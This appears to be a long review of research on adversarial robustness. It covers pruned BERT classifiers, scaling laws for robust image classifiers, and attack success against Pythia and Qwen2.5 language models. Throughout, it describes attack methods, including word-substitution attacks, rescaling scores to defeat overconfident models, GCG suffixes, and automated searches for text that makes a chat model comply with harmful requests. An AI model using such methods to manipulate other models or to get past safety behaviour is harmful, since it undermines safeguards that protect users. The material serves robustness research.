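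| Model | Parameters (millions) | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned BERT | 85 | 92.3 / 12.7 | 94.7 / 19.1 | 95.1 / 7.4 |
| Averaged BERT (starting point) | 85 | 91.4 / 30.4 | 94.4 / 48.5 | 95.2 / 44.4 |
| New method, 30% removed | 60 | 90.2 / 42.3 | 93.8 / 48.6 | 94.6 / 57.3 |
| New method, 50% removed | 43 | 88.3 / 43.1 | 93.4 / 48.5 | 94.2 / 53.2 |
| New method, 87.5% removed | 11 | 85.6 / 37.6 | 92.4 / 41.3 | 91.6 / 35.6 |
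| Magnitude pruning, 50% removed | 43 | 92.6 / 4.8 | 94.9 / 7.1 | 94.1 / 7.7 |
| Robust ticket, 50% removed | 43 | 90.5 / 24.8 | 94.8 / 28.8 | 93.2 / 31.5 |
| Robust ticket, 87.5% removed | 11 | 85.2 / 7.8 | 91.8 / 8.3 | 89.2 / 6.5 |

At 50 percent sparsity on SST-2, the new method's accuracy under attack is nine times that of magnitude pruning. Du and colleagues' method, which discourages reliance on easy examples, reached 9.7 percent at the same size. Size cannot account for such differences because the pruned models have equal numbers of weights.

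Pruning affects the averaged model itself less consistently. Removing half the weights raised accuracy under attack by 12.7 points on SST-2 and 8.8 points on IMDB but left it unchanged on AG News. Li's group tested on 872 sentences from SST-2 and 500 texts from each of the other datasets, so sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about 2 points. The two gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Pruning also lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points on SST-2 and 1.0 on IMDB.

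With seven eighths of the weights removed, the SST-2 model was still more accurate under attack than its full-size source, but the other two models were not. The 11 million parameters given as this model's size exclude BERT's word embeddings, which hold about 25 million more and were all kept. Counting them, the model has about a third of the original 110 million parameters.

The new method also outperformed robust tickets under two attacks other than TextFooler. At 50 percent sparsity on SST-2, its accuracy was 52.0 percent under BERT-Attack, which uses a second BERT to propose replacement words, compared with 28.3 percent for the robust ticket. Under TextBugger, which also alters characters, the figures were 50.3 and 35.6 percent. Li and colleagues do not give the averaged model's results under these two attacks, so only the TextFooler results support the finding that pruning can improve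 on that model.

The method also worked when exactly 32 of every 64 consecutive weights had to remain, a regular pattern that is easier for hardware to use. With this restriction, accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was 44.3 percent, about the same as without it.

### Pruning or retraining

Magnitude pruning started from the same averaged model and ended at 4.8 percent, but this is not clear evidence that removing weights destroyed the knowledge that made the model robust. This version of magnitude pruning also retrains the model after removing weights, which the new method does not do. Retraining on clean data can erase robustness by itself, as it did in the pruned image classifier of Thorsteinsson and colleagues.

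The clean accuracies suggest that something similar happened here. The magnitude-pruned model had 92.6 percent clean accuracy on SST-2, slightly more than its averaged source and about the same as an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. Retraining may have returned it to an ordinary solution, losing the 18 points gained by averaging, and pruning may then have caused the remaining 8-point loss. Retraining the averaged model without pruning it would show how much of the loss comes from each step.

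A baseline that combines distillation with quantisation after training slightly supports this reading. Li's group list it as the only other method in their main comparison that needs no retraining. With seven eighths of the weights removed, it had 17.8 percent accuracy under attack on SST-2, compared with 7.8 percent for the robust ticket and 3.6 percent for the method of Du and colleagues. On the other two datasets, however, the three baselines were within 7 points of one another.

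Retraining is unlikely to be the full explanation. FreeLB raised the full-size BERT from 12.7 to 28.3 percent on SST-2, but adding it to magnitude pruning gave only 7.9 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had little effect because words are discrete and because pruning had removed too much knowledge. Words are also discrete for the full-size model, where FreeLB worked well, so of these two reasons only the loss of knowledge could explain the difference. A lack of capacity could also explain it, though the new method shows that a network with as few weights can represent a far more robust solution.

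The comparison with robust tickets is also flawed because those subnetworks are fine-tuned from BERT's original pre-trained weights, so they did not benefit from the averaged start. At 30 percent sparsity, the new method led them by 2 to 15 points, depending on the dataset. The averaged model itself led ordinary BERT by 18 to 37 points, so a better starting model could account for the whole difference at this sparsity. The case for the pruning method is stronger at 87.5 percent sparsity, where robust tickets fell below 9 percent on every dataset and the new method stayed above 35 percent.

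### More robust than its source

The method's clearest success, on SST-2, contradicts the claim that robustness is proportional to retained pre-trained knowledge. The model with half the weights scores 43.1 for robustness, against 30.4 for the averaged BERT it was pruned from. If the claim were true, the pruned model would hold 142 percent of the averaged model's pre-trained knowledge, but removing weights and refitting the rest to reproduce the averaged model's outputs cannot add any.

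Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the regularising effect of a sparse architecture, but they do not test this. Clean accuracy dropped on all three datasets, which counts against their explanation, as it does against Xu and colleagues' similar explanation for quantisation. Pruning may have removed shortcuts faster than general knowledge, as it seems to have done with the memorised names in the multilingual models of Ogueji and colleagues. Robustness would then depend on the balance between shortcuts and general knowledge, and a model could become more robust while losing some of both.

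The refitting step may also explain the improvement. Before removing anything from a layer, the method solves for new weights on a few hundred sentences, and it also refits the classifier. This is a form of training, though it uses no gradient descent. Refitting the averaged model at zero sparsity would show whether the improvement requires pruning.

Research on compression in general gives no simple reason to expect sparsity to protect a model. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few neurons or a few directions dominate each layer, which makes the rest easy to remove. Suppose a layer can stretch its input along four independent directions, and the squares of the four stretching factors add up to 4. Each factor is 1 if they are all equal, but if one direction has all the strength, its factor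 is 2, and an attacker who pushes along it has twice the effect. The group found this vulnerability in experiments on several architectures, and it persisted under adversarial training.

The two findings are compatible because Barsbey and colleagues' result concerns whole neurons and directions, while the 2023 method removes the same share of weights from every row and so keeps every neuron. Barsbey and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and excessive sparsity reduced it. The SST-2 results show the same rise and fall.

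### Knowledge without a measurement

The term "proportional" implies two measured quantities, but the 2023 experiments measure only robustness. In place of knowledge, Li's group use closeness to the full-size model. They take two models with half the weights removed, one pruned by their method and the other by magnitude pruning with adversarial training, and compare how far each model's internal representations of a sentence lie from those of the averaged BERT.

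| Layer | Magnitude pruning, original sentence | New method, original sentence | Magnitude pruning, altered sentence | New method, altered sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0.687 | 0.223 | 0.690 | 0.035 |

The new method stays closer at all twelve layers. But the distances appear to come from a single pair of sentences, the one about Nolan, and the group chose its examples from attacks that its model withstood and the others did not. The result is also nearly guaranteed, because the method's objective is to reproduce the full-size model's outputs layer by layer. It shows that the optimisation worked, but supporting the hypothesis would require a correlation between distance and robustness across many models and sentences.

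These distances are also measured to the wrong model for a claim about pre-training. They are measured to the averaged BERT after fine-tuning, which already has more than twice an ordinary BERT's accuracy under attack. A model that closely copies a robust one should inherit some of its robustness, whether that robustness came from pre-training, adversarial training or averaging. HYDRA preserved most of an image classifier's robustness in a similar way, without any language pre-training.

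Other pruning research uses the same proxy for knowledge. *Accurate Retraining-free Pruning for Pretrained Encoder-based Language Models* (2023) defines a model's knowledge by its label predictions and intermediate representations, then selects attention heads and neurons that preserve both. That definition works for keeping a compressed model accurate, but it is little help in judging whether the model understands synonyms. One could test that separately, for instance by having the pruned network fill in missing words.

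The results for BERT-large are also inconclusive. The averaged version, with 309 million parameters outside the embeddings, beats the averaged BERT-base by 6.0 points under attack on SST-2, 8.0 on AG News and 4.0 on IMDB. Either size or knowledge could explain this, because a larger model may learn more during pre-training. Pruning half of BERT-large raised its accuracy under attack from 36.4 to 47.1 percent on SST-2 and from 48.4 to 55.8 on IMDB, but lowered it from 56.5 to 53.5 on AG News.

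In some of these comparisons, how a model was prepared matters more than its size. On SST-2, the pruned BERT-base with 11 million parameters scored 37.6 percent under attack, about the same as the full-size BERT-large, which has 28 times as many parameters. On AG News, though, BERT-large was 15 points ahead.

### Keeping pre-trained features without pruning

A better test of the hypothesis holds size constant and changes only how much pre-trained knowledge a model retains. Dong, Lin and colleagues had run such an experiment two years earlier, in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). They added a term to adversarial training, weighted by α, that rewards the fine-tuned BERT for keeping its features predictable from those of the original pre-trained model. The table shows accuracy on IMDB under two synonym attacks, one of which evolves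 a population of candidate texts.

| Training | α | Evolutionary attack (%) | PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 76.5 | 69.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.10 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Adversarial | 0.30 | 76.2 | 69.5 |

Retaining pre-trained features added about 2 points at the best setting of α and less at higher values. Adversarial training alone had added 37 points under the evolutionary attack and 28 under PWWS. On SNLI, a sentence-pair task, the best setting also added between 1 and 2 points. Retaining pre-trained knowledge therefore seems to have a real but small effect on a full-size model, and to work best when the model keeps much less than everything.

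Dong and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved from their pre-trained values. When they put more emphasis on robustness in training, the weights moved further. They caution that this distance is a poor proxy for what a model has forgotten. Still, a model can become more robust while moving away from its pre-trained state, and Zheng and colleagues even improved BERT's accuracy under attack by replacing some pre-trained weights with random ones.

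Their experiments also include RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but much more pre-training. If robustness increased with pre-trained knowledge, RoBERTa should do better throughout. With the same adversarial training, it beat BERT by 7 points on SNLI under the evolutionary attack (82.6 to 75.7 percent) but trailed by 4.5 points on IMDB.

Two further methods improve robustness while limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model. *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (2021) trains small added modules instead of all the model's parameters, which keeps the result close to the pre-trained model. *ROSE* (2022) blocks updates identified as unreliable during fine-tuning. Both fit the knowledge hypothesis, but they also fit the rival explanation that restricting training prevents overfitting. The adapter study suggests that training fewer parameters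 makes optimisation easier, and *ROSE* reports solutions in flatter regions of the loss.

*ROSE* comes closer than the pruning work to measuring knowledge separately from size. It probed what a model's representations encode and found more reliance on deeper linguistic features and less on individual words. Probing pruned models at several levels of sparsity would test the 2023 claim more directly than measuring their distance from the full-size model.

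### Confidence and the strength of the attack

All the text results so far depend on attacks that track changes in a model's confidence. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that such attacks can badly overstate robustness. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type as BERT, on short film reviews and divided its class scores by a very small number. This raised its average confidence to 99.98 percent without changing any of its predicted labels. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8 to 54.4 percent because deleting or replacing a word no longer produced a visible change in confidence.

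The attacker can undo this by rescaling the scores to realistic confidence levels, searching for adversarial texts on the rescaled copy, and submitting them to the original model. Accuracy returned to 17.8 percent. Several adversarially trained models lost most of their apparent robustness in the same way. One model's accuracy fell from 58.0 to 17.7 percent because a normalisation step in training had made it extremely confident.

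Li and colleagues report no such check. Their method refits the layer that produces the class scores, so it could change the model's confidence as well as its decisions. BERT-Attack and TextBugger depend on those scores as much as TextFooler does. It is only a possibility that the pruned models are overconfident. The direction of any change in confidence also matters, since making DeBERTa underconfident had a far smaller effect, raising its accuracy under TextFooler by 3 points. Testing both the averaged and the pruned BERT after rescaling would take little work and would bear directly on the 12.7-point gain from pruning.

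Raina and colleagues also found a training change that raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8 to 26.8 percent, measured after rescaling. They divided the class scores by 200 during training, which forces the network to push the scores for different classes further apart. They did not change the architecture, the number of parameters or the pre-trained starting point.

### Follow-up to 2026

No independent group appears to have replicated the 2023 experiments, but later studies of larger models are relevant to parts of them. *UniComp* (2026) compared two ways of removing half the weights from the 8-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. SparseGPT, a faster relative of the Hessian-based method, adjusts the remaining weights, while Wanda chooses which weights to remove by their size and the size of their inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. On a combined set of robustness tests,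 SparseGPT kept 92.9 percent of the original model's score and Wanda kept 84.2 percent.

This agrees with the 2023 finding that the choice and adjustment of weights matter at equal sparsity. But most of the difference came from unfamiliar kinds of task rather than from perturbed text. On the tests with perturbed text and instructions, SparseGPT kept 97 percent of the original score and Wanda kept 92 percent. Neither matched the unpruned model overall, so the improvement on SST-2 did not recur. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that pruned models do poorly on altered versions of school mathematics problems.

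*Pruning for Protection* (2024) did find that a pruned model resisted attacks better than the original. It removed 10 to 40 percent of the weights from LLaMA-2, a chat model, without fine-tuning it afterwards, and used an automated search for text that makes the model comply with harmful requests. With 30 percent of the weights removed, the attack succeeded significantly less often than on the full model. However, resisting such requests is a different task from classifying reviews, and a model can also resist them because it has become less able to follow the attacker's instructions.

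## Scaling laws for robust image classifiers, 2023 to 2025

The BERT experiments could not separate a model's size from what it had learned in pre-training. Image classifiers pose a similar problem, because researchers usually train larger networks on more data and for longer. Comparing two sizes shows the difference in robustness only for the data and training time used. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that vary in size, data and training time. Researchers can use it to estimate how much of the robustness comes from size and to predict results for networks that nobody has trained.

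### Separate terms for size and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present the most detailed scaling law for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their 238 training runs used more than 10²² arithmetic operations. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, using TRADES on ten-step PGD examples. This takes about nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training.

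CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the group trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic ones from seven versions of image-generating software. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best. The networks saw almost every image only once, so more training meant new images.

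For a network with N parameters trained on D images, the fitted loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E,\qquad B=9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28},\quad E=0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. The last term sets a minimum loss that neither a larger network nor more data can reduce, though better images can. The loss, L, combines performance on clean and attacked test images, and a second fit converts it to robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496L.

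For a network with 267 million parameters trained on 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms of the formula are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561. The first term reflects the network's limited size, which therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the loss. The table shows the formula's results when one factor changes. The accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and are about one percentage point higher than they would be under AutoAttack.

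| Change | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8 |
| Ten times as many parameters | 72.8 |
| Ten times as many images | 74.1 |
| Perfect image quality | 74.3 |
| Unlimited parameters | 75.5 |

Even a network of unlimited size would gain less than 5 points if its training data stayed the same. Added size helps small networks more. Going from 6 to 36 million parameters adds about 4 points, and going from 36 to 267 million adds about 3.

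The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and number of images. With good images, the best values of the two grow at roughly the same rate. With the worst images, a different fitting method showed that the best network size grew faster than the number of images. With ten times the compute, the best network was 5.4 times as large, compared with 3.6 times for one of the better generators. Capacity would therefore matter more to a researcher working with poor data.

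By this standard, the previous record network was too large for its training compute. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images, and it reached 71.59 percent. They could match the old record with 20 percent less compute. Their best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, reached 73.71 percent.

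The formula adds the effects of size and data, so it predicts the same gain from a larger network however much data there is. The smallest networks did worse than predicted on large, high-quality datasets, and the group left these runs out of the main fit. Including them changed the constants only slightly, but the formula probably understates how much a very small network loses when data are plentiful.

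### A ceiling near 90 percent

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, only the floor of 0.48 remains, or 89.8 percent robust accuracy. A second formula, in which poor image quality limits the benefit of adding more images, has a floor of 0.52, or about 87 percent. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond any network in the study, so the evidence for a ceiling is stronger than the evidence for its exact value.

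Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people do better. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled those attacked images and then the clean originals. Their average accuracy was 90.46 percent, assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly.

Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. In one, the perturbation made people mistake a horse for a dog. The group used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 images invalid, 39 percent of them because they appeared to show a different class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the human average to 96.46 percent.

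These errors are part of R*, the robust error that comes from the task itself, so no increase in capacity could remove them. But the close match between the human average and the ceiling may be partly luck. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the colleagues. An attacker who could optimise images against a person would presumably fool people more often.

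Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times the compute used for the network that reached 73.71 percent accuracy. The estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, and it is very sensitive to the maximum accuracy it assumes, because the predicted gains become tiny near that maximum.

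### Robustness as a function of compute

A smaller study had reached a similarly pessimistic view a few months earlier. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size (from 36 to 266 million parameters), loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training. Some runs added a million synthetic images.

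They divided the runs into 19 bands of compute, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\text{compute}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60 percent to 61.4. Going from 60 to 70 percent would take about five million times the compute. This estimate is very uncertain because the exponent, 0.01, is rounded to two decimals. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce the estimate to about 30,000 times.

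This formula cannot isolate the effect of capacity, because compute rises with network size, longer training and more attack steps. The synthetic data never exceeded a million images, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues used up to hundreds of millions, so a shortage of data may explain part of the flat curve.

The group trained a statistical model to predict each network's accuracy under AutoAttack from its settings. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. Accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging in networks trained without synthetic images, but less on those choices and more on size in networks trained with them. Gowal and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2020, when extra images helped their larger networks at least as much as their smaller ones.

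Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a 2021 paper's result of 63.58 percent for a 70-layer network. Their version, using the published settings, reached 59.92 percent, and they checked their code and settings without finding the cause. The gap of more than 3.6 points is larger than the predicted gain from enlarging a network from 36 to 267 million parameters, so undocumented training details can hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

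### Enough capacity for the training set

If networks were too small to be robust, they should fit even their training images poorly under attack. Prach and Lampert (2024) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, using networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If such a network scores the correct class more than √2·ε above every other class, no perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change its answer. The share of images that meet this condition is the certified robust accuracy.

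Both of Prach and Lampert's network designs fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly after 3,000 passes through the data. One, a plain fully connected network, had almost perfect certified accuracy on training images even for perturbations of length 1, about seven times the usual limit. Both did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity "is not the current bottleneck", though they expect larger networks to help once there is much more training data.

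When models were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep compute constant, each doubling of the dataset added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Increasing only the compute helped much less. The 2024 scaling law gives a smaller gain from data, just over 1 point for doubling a set of 100 million synthetic images, but it concerns a different attack and far larger datasets.

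They also proved that the amount of data needed can grow much faster than in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues. As in Nakkiran's random table, a tiny feature reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it, leaving only larger features linked to the label by a random rule. With 22 larger features, each equal to +1 or −1, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2 percent of them. Under attack, a learner of any size can only guess the labels of the rest.

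CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the images vary most, leaving only about 2 percent of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified about 85 percent of test images correctly. A small perturbation can overwrite such faint signals, so a robust classifier has to use the stronger ones, from which it is harder to generalise.

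### A billion parameters on ImageNet

The largest experiment of this period used ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for training vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Most of the training uses shrunken images and attacks of one or two steps, and a short final stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks. Pictures collected from the web have captions but no labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption.

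The largest model had 1.01 billion parameters and trained on about 1.3 billion images. At ε = 4/255 it reached 71.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6 percent for the previous best model, which had 197 million parameters. This 11.4-point gain can't be credited to size, because the new model also had a different architecture and trained on about a thousand times as many distinct images with 12 times the compute.

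Some intermediate runs change fewer variables at once. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for three sizes of vision transformer (base, large and huge). ImageNet-1K is the usual dataset of about 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21K has about 13 million.

| Main change | Robust accuracy (%) | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Base to large, ImageNet-1K | 52.5 → 54.7 | None |
| Large to huge, ImageNet-1K | 54.7 → 54.9 | Patch size, attack steps |
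| Large, ImageNet-21K added | 54.7 → 56.1 | None |
| Large, longer training | 56.1 → 58.3 | None |
| Large to huge, ImageNet-21K added | 58.3 → 60.5 | Patch size, attack steps, image size |
| Huge, web images and longer training | 60.5 → 68.2 | None |

The largest gain, 7.7 points, came from using more data and training longer without changing the network. On the same web images, going from the huge model to the billion-parameter one raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.8 to 71.0 percent.

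The effects of model size and data also seem to depend on each other. The huge model barely improved on the large one with ImageNet-1K, but led it by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K and longer training. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more data to reach their potential. If so, a formula that adds the two effects is too simple, and the 7.7-point gain might have been smaller in a small network. Testing this would require training every size on every dataset for the same length of time, and AdvXL covers only a few of those combinations.

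### Parameter counts without a worst-case attack

A more recent study gives size a much larger role. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published image models on ImageNet and fitted their average attack success rate, in percent, to the number of parameters N:

$$\text{attack success rate}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N$$

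Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by 13.4 points. In a similar fit, a tenfold increase in the number of training images lowers it by only 3.2 points. Larger models tend to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When the group fitted both together, the effect of size was still 12.5 points, while that of data fell to 0.5.

These "attacks" include random changes to colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, altered objects, natural corruptions such as those caused by weather, and artistic versions of the same subjects. None of them searches for a model's mistakes by using its gradients or trying many variants until one works. The results show how models handle unusual images, which is a useful property, but they do not measure resistance to the worst perturbation an attacker can find.

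ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, illustrates the difference. In the 2025 study, close to 50 percent of attacks on it succeeded, so it kept about half of its correct answers. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a conventionally trained ResNet-50 at 0.00 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet, against perturbations too small for most people to notice. The 2025 study acknowledges that gradient-based attacks might not follow the same trend.

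Even for unusual images, the formula omits important factors. It predicts a rate of 19.9 percent for the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million selected images without labels, but the measured rate was 10.3 percent. The formula also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it cannot hold indefinitely. The best evidence that size helps is that larger models did better within the DINOv2 family, whose four members have between 23 million and 1.14 billion parameters and the same training data.

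Training could also compensate for smaller model size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images covered with geometric patterns. This network and a DINOv2 model more than three times its size came closest to human accuracy on the hardest patterns. The fine-tuned network generalised to new shapes and rotations but not to new colours.

### The best results in 2026

The public rankings offer another check on the scaling laws because they include several training recipes at more than one model size. In spring 2026, the 366-million-parameter network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.71 percent robust accuracy, and their 79-million-parameter network was third, with 71.59 percent. The wide network from 2017 scored 44.04 percent.

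The second-ranked model, with a robust accuracy of 73.10 percent, was the leading network with an extra operation added after training. AutoAttack had measured the modified network at 75.28 percent, which would have put it first, but an attack that substituted a usable gradient for the added operation brought it below the original network.

Three recipes on the list allow us to compare networks of 36 million and about 267 million parameters trained with the same number of synthetic images. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

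| Recipe | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 1 million images | 60.73 | 64.20 | 3.5 |
| 2022, 1 million images | 61.04 | 63.35 | 2.3 |
| 2021, 100 million images | 63.38 | 66.10 | 2.7 |

The 2024 law predicts a gain of 2.9 points for the same change in size. It was fitted without any of these networks, so the agreement supports its estimate of the gain from increasing size in this range.

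Better training has brought much larger gains at a fixed size. The same 70-layer design, with 267 million parameters, reached 57.14 percent in 2020 without extra data and 70.69 percent in 2023 with 50 million synthetic images. A 2023 network with 36 million parameters, trained on 20 million synthetic images, reached 67.31 percent, more than any of the larger networks in the table.

The best ImageNet model in the tables published by Croce and colleagues is a Swin-L, a vision transformer with 197 million parameters, which had 59.68 percent robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. Those tables omit some models, including AdvXL, which had 71.0 percent.

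Increasing model size appears to improve robustness more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. One group trained two designs at two sizes each, with the same number of images and attack steps. Increasing the parameters from about 88 to 197 million raised robust accuracy from 56.16 to 59.56 percent for Swin, and from 55.82 to 58.48 percent for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Slightly more than doubling the parameters improved robust accuracy about as much as a sevenfold increase did on CIFAR-10.

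## Model size and robustness in large language models, 2024 to 2026

Adding parameters to an image classifier usually makes it a little more robust, as long as it trains on adversarial examples. Researchers can test the effect of size over a much wider range in language models, because developers release families of models that share a design and differ mainly in parameter count. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used two such families in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* to test whether larger models are more robust without adversarial training, and whether adversarial training works better on larger models.

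### Models, tasks and attacks

The main family is Pythia, ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To turn each model into a classifier, the group replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, which left the models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of each task.

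The Pythia models share their architecture and pre-training data, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size than the BERT studies did. It still doesn't separate that effect from the effect of pre-trained knowledge.

The second family, Qwen2.5, is newer and more capable, but the comparison is less controlled because the amount of training text appears to vary with model size. Howe and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They estimate that the smallest was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

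Two of the six classification tasks are detecting spam and judging whether an IMDB film review is positive. In Helpful, the model picks the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and in Harmless, the less harmful one. PasswordMatch requires it to decide whether two strings are the same, and WordLength which of two words is longer. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, measures whether a chat model refuses harmful requests.

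The three attacks, GCG, BEAST and RandomToken, each add a short string to the text without changing the original words, so a spam email is still spam after the attack. GCG is the strongest and the only one that uses the model's gradients.

### Size without adversarial training

Size helped a great deal on IMDB, where GCG succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size brought no clear benefit.

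Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pre-training dataset, much of it written by larger models, also reduced these differences.

These success rates depend on how long the attack runs. The group ran GCG for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and for two steps on the other classification tasks, to keep the rates away from 0 and 100 percent. This means the rates are not comparable between tasks. A longer attack would also succeed more often against the largest IMDB model.

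A better measure is how much an attacker gains from extra compute. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

The exponent a describes how fast the attacker's odds of success rise with compute. With a = 1, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10, and with a = 0.5 by about 3.2. Howe and colleagues express κ as a fraction of pre-training compute. In Pythia, the compute for pre-training and for each attack step both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a given number of attack steps is the same fraction at every model size.

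The table shows how *a* changes when a Pythia model under GCG attack becomes ten times larger. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that size accounts for. Clean accuracy is the lowest of several training runs, listed first for the smallest model and then for the largest.

| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Change in a for a tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 86.1 → 95.5 | −0.42 | 0.78 |
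| Helpful | 60.9 → 60.9 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | 59.4 → 68.8 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | 98.0 → 99.0 | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| PasswordMatch | 99.5 → 99.5 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| WordLength | 87.6 → 96.0 | +0.07 | 0.02 |

The attacker's return clearly falls with model size on IMDB and Helpful. On the other four tasks the relation is weak or absent, and under BEAST the return on Spam rises by 0.14 for each tenfold increase in size. Gains in clean accuracy are a poor predictor of where size will help. On WordLength, clean accuracy rises by 8.4 points but the attacker's return does not fall, while on Helpful the return falls without any gain in clean accuracy.

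Some of this unevenness is chance. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models from several checkpoints in the last 3 percent of pre-training, when a model's abilities should hardly be changing. Robustness varied widely between these checkpoints. The differences between checkpoints or random seeds could exceed the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. The group suggests that training can reach many solutions that perform equally well on clean text, that only some of these resist attack, and that model size has little effect on which one training reaches.

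Mądry and colleagues observed in 2017 that greater capacity helps even without adversarial training, but for image classifiers much of that effect came from gradient masking. Masking is less likely to explain the gains in Pythia, because attacks that do not use gradients gave a similarly uneven pattern. Greater size can therefore give an undefended language model real robustness on some tasks. However, the 2017 observation does not hold in general, since a fiftyfold increase in size can make a model easier to fool.

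### Adversarial training at every size

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attack the current model on 200 examples, add the attacked examples to a pool, and train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text. The attack becomes stronger as training goes on.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20 percent on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. On the Spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pre-training compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10 percent of the time after training that used only 0.001 percent of pre-training compute.

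Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round took more. The compute per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Even if the largest needed only one round where the smallest needed 60, it would use about 25 times as much compute.

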